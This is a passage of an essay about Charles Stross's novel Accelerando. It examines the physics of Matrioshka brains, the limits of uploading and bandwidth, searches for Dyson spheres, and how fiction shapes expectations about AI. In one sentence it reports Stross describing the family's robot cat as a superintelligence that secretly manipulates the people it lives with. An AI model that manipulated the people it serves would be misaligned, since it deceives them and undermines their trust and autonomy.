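When the shells are added up, the temperatures in the middle cancel, which leaves:

total = (P / k ln 2) × (1/T_outermost − 1/T_star)

In theory, one perfect shell at the outermost temperature could do as much as the whole set. Multiple shells help because no real device converts sunlight that efficiently in a single step, and because the inner shells are small enough for messages to cross quickly. The table gives an example with three shells around the Sun.

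| Temperature of shell | Distance from the Sun | Time for light to cross the shell | Share of all erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 kelvins | 7 million km | 48 seconds | 8% |
| 600 kelvins | 64 million km | 7 minutes | 23% |
| 200 kelvins | 580 million km | 64 minutes | 69% |

Most of the computing takes place in the shell with the worst communication. A colder outer shell would do still more, but it would have to be much larger. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list post from December 1999, describes the extreme case, in which the last layer is almost as cold as the background radiation of space and needs a huge radiator. Even at 5 kelvins, that layer would be a fifth of a light year across. In the shared fictional universe Orion's Arm, Bowers (2002) accepts that the speed of light limits such a brain and avoids the limit with wormholes, which nobody knows how to make.

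The inner shell is the optimistic part of the design. NASA has run simple silicon carbide circuits for a year at 500°C (about 770 kelvins), but no known transistor works at the melting point of iron. A society could omit that shell and lose little, since it does only 8% of the work.

Amber's father expected the solar system to support about a hundred billion times as many people as the Earth, as uploads. This is a conservative estimate in terms of energy, because it allows each person about 580 kilowatts, and the earlier calculation put a brain-equivalent on 2025 chips at about 100 watts. Bradbury's much higher figure allows 6 to 63 watts per brain. A real brain uses about 20, so he was assuming machines roughly as efficient as the brain.

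Manfred's measure, computation per gram, is a poor guide to what such a society would lack, because a society that wanted to think more would run short of power long before it ran short of matter. If all the planets' mass became computronium, the Sun's output would come to 0.14 milliwatts per gram, a hundredth of what a gram of brain uses. Passing the energy through several shells would increase this only by a factor of a few. The four rocky planets make up less than half a percent of the total mass, and if only they were converted, each gram would get about 32 milliwatts. The extra matter would still be useful for memory and for large, cold radiators.

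### Uploads, bandwidth and missing aliens

Uploading is much less certain than the shells. The researchers in the novel begin with the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 nerve cells that controls part of the stomach. Biologists have known its wiring for decades. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified model of one of its circuits, and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. A map of the connections is therefore not enough to predict what the circuit will do. It may be possible to scan a human brain well enough to run it, but nobody has done this even for the lobster's cluster.

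The bandwidth argument is better. Suppose a human upload takes up 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about five for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons. NASA's fastest laser link to a deep-space probe carried 267 million bits a second in 2023. At that rate, the upload would take about three weeks to send, and a mind a billion times larger would take 60 million years. Better links would shorten these times, but a very large mind would still have good reason to stay at home.

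Some might still leave. A probe can carry a small mind or none, and a single group could fill a galaxy by sending out self-copying probes. Stross's explanation works only if every faction in every civilisation stays home, whereas Hutter expects members of a virtual society who seek more computing power to outcompete those who don't. Accelerando also includes a network of alien "routers" that carry minds between stars, apparently faster than light, which would contradict known physics.

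Such brains are common in the novel, and astronomers can partly check whether they are common in reality. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports that the physicist Carrigan searched data from the infrared satellite IRAS, whose spectrometer could have detected a shell around a Sun-like star up to about 1,000 light years away. That range includes a million such stars, and he ended up with 17 candidates, none of them confirmed. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars and found seven candidates. Other astronomers soon showed that background galaxies probably explain three of those.

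These searches are good evidence that warm shells are rare in our part of the galaxy. They are weaker evidence that Matrioshka brains are rare, because an outer shell as cold as liquid nitrogen glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 38 micrometres, beyond the range of Carrigan's spectrometer.

### What the finished computer would know

Manfred takes for granted that more computation means more thought, and Stross's threshold implies that more thought soon takes the world beyond anything people can foresee. Stross is less confident of this in the later chapters. When Amber visits an alien Matrioshka brain, she is disappointed to find no exotic science and nothing she can't understand. Its builders have disappeared. Legal and financial programs now fill it, breeding, copying themselves and using passing travellers as money, and most of its almost unlimited computation goes into fraud.

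Stross says little about experiments, and turning planets into computers would destroy much that scientists might want to study. Before dismantling Pluto, a society could record its glaciers in great detail, but it would have to decide what to measure without knowing which questions would matter later. The outer shells of a Matrioshka brain would also block the view of the stars from the inner ones, so anyone living there would need instruments outside the outermost shell. The brain's new data would have to come from whatever laboratories and telescopes its builders had kept.

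### Stross's doubts

Stross does not expect any of this to happen soon. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes his complaint that readers of the novel write to him as though he were a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". Extropians were early enthusiasts for uploading and life extension. To correct that impression, he published his essay "Three Arguments Against the Singularity" in 2011. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) lists the essay's subjects as human-level AI, uploading and living in a simulation.

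Stross argues that human intelligence grew out of a primate's body and its struggle to survive, neither of which is much use to a machine, and that people want tools that serve them and have no purposes of their own. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* quotes his view that such a tool is no more likely to make itself smarter than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle. He expects uploading to be possible in principle but to cause bitter religious disputes. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) gives his forecast that machines will become more and more attentive to our needs, without a fast or slow take-off.

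The argument about what people want has become less convincing. AI companies now openly try to build systems that improve AI, although the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem were still tools. The argument from the body is similar to the view that concepts need a body, and has the same weaknesses. None of his arguments is about energy or matter, so a reader can accept all of them and still think that the shells would work.

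Ramez Naam, another novelist who writes about uploaded brains, has had the same trouble with his readers. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post that first ran on Stross's blog, he said people naturally assume he believes a singularity is coming. He argued that very little work on strong AI was under way because nobody had much incentive to do it. That claim was reasonable at the time but stopped being true within a few years.

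Stross has since become more critical of how people read the novel. In 2013, he wrote that it only looks optimistic, since most of humanity dies in the background and the family's charming robot cat is a superintelligence that manipulates them. In a 2023 talk titled "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he complained that technology billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they read when young, although its writers only meant to entertain.

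### Chiang, Egan and Banks

Other well-known stories would give a reader very different expectations. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a former zookeeper spends years raising "digients", childlike software creatures that live in a virtual world. She concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", so common sense that takes twenty years to acquire can't be acquired faster.

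Taken literally, the phrase means that no program much shorter than the experience could reproduce it, which is false of most recordings. As a claim about learning, it is partly right. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense in a few months of training, but they learned it from the writing of people who spent their lives acquiring it. Even if someone has to have the experience first, only the first digient would need the twenty years, since the rest could be copies.

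Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008) is closer to Hutter's virtual society. A billionaire evolves simulated creatures on an extremely fast computer so that they will make discoveries for him, and he treats them cruelly to speed up their evolution. Instead, they learn enough about the physics of his world to create their own universe, and leave. Living in a simulation was enough to make them intelligent, but they needed facts about the physical world to get out.

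Physicists have discussed the ending seriously. In 1990, Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven calculated whether someone could in principle create a new universe in a laboratory through a quantum process. They could not settle the question without a theory of quantum gravity. In their scenario the new universe disconnects from the old one, so it is unclear how anyone could move into it.

The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels run a rich interstellar civilisation and explore imaginary universes with different laws of nature in their spare time. *Excession* (1996) adds that a Mind must never forget where its off switches are, since all these universes run on hardware in the real one. The plot centres on a physical object that none of the Minds had foreseen, despite their practice with invented worlds. Of these writers, Banks comes closest to separating the two questions, because his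 Minds never run out of things to work out and the real universe can still surprise them.

### Influence and resemblance

People in technology have read these books. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in Iain Banks's Culture novels, and in 2018 he described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about. Demis Hassabis has called the novels a formative influence. Amodei discusses one of them near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he says in the same essay that he avoids the tone of science fiction because it brings in unstated assumptions.

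Scientists sometimes acknowledge what they borrow from fiction. Gregory Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues have proposed computers made from the carbon-rich dust that ageing stars blow into space. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports that they call these "black clouds" and acknowledge that the name comes from Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel about an intelligent cloud. They also took the image from Hoyle, but their account of the dust comes from astronomy.

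*Accelerando* has a smaller documented following. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a forum post, treats the opening chapters as a scenario for how AI might develop and estimates when each gadget will exist. Its title does not fit well with Stross's own account of the plot. Broderick (2012) places Stross among the pioneers of singularity science fiction, alongside Vernor Vinge and Banks. But the novel's acknowledgements thank Damien Broderick and Warren Ellis for reading early drafts, so neither reader is evidence that its ideas spread far beyond Stross's own circle.

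Recent statements about the Sun sound much like Accelerando. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondered on a podcast whether people might one day build a Dyson sphere for data centres. In January 2026, SpaceX told the American regulator that its million satellites would be a first step towards a civilisation that harnesses the Sun's full power. When SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI the following month, Musk wrote of building a "sentient sun". Ellis sets a proposal to turn the Moon into a supercomputer next to Manfred's speech, which it closely resembles.

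None of these statements mentions *Accelerando*. SpaceX's wording comes from a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the energy they control. Companies also have ordinary reasons to consider orbit, including the wait for grid connections on Earth. Showing that the book had influence would require evidence that somebody's plans would have been different without it, such as early notes or a first-hand account. Dyson gave such an account of Stapledon's influence. The documented link for the Sun-powered computers of 2026 is to science fiction in general and, in Musk's case, to Banks.

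Two studies of AI stories also leave open whether fiction leads readers to expect faster learning or larger computers, because neither measured this. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, such as immortality and a life of ease, and four corresponding fears, such as obsolescence and revolt. None of these eight themes is about whether there is a limit to what machines could know. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on films and attitudes to autonomous weapons. They asked whether science fiction affects political opinion and answered "Yes and No".

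### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 essay against "generalization from fictional evidence". People who have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* tend to discuss AI as though the films were historical cases, even though a screenwriter chose every event to serve the story. If novelists would write about Matrioshka brains just as readily whether or not anyone could build one, then by Bayes' rule a novel about them doesn't change the odds that one can be built.

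Vivid detail makes a scenario feel more likely, although each added detail makes it less likely. The future in *Accelerando* requires uploading, atom-by-atom manufacturing, machines that can dismantle planets, minds that want to do so, governments that fail to stop them and an economy that excludes people. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 1 in 64.

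But stories are a good source of hypotheses, and where a hypothesis comes from doesn't affect whether it is true. Stapledon's light traps led to Dyson's proposal and eventually to searches of millions of stars. Yudkowsky made his case about learning from little evidence through a short story. Einstein's falling man was also an invention, and it was useful because anyone could work out what followed from it. Parts of *Accelerando* are useful in the same way. Bradbury's shells obey known laws, so a reader can calculate how much they would compute and find where the novel exaggerates. Nobody can do this for Economics 2.0, because Stross was free to make up how it works.

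Accelerando's most interesting suggestion for this subject may be the alien brain full of swindlers. Technical forecasts usually estimate how much computation a society could have, but seldom how much of it competition would use up. Researchers could start investigating this now by letting large groups of AI agents trade and compete in a simulated economy and measuring what share of their computing power goes into finding things out.
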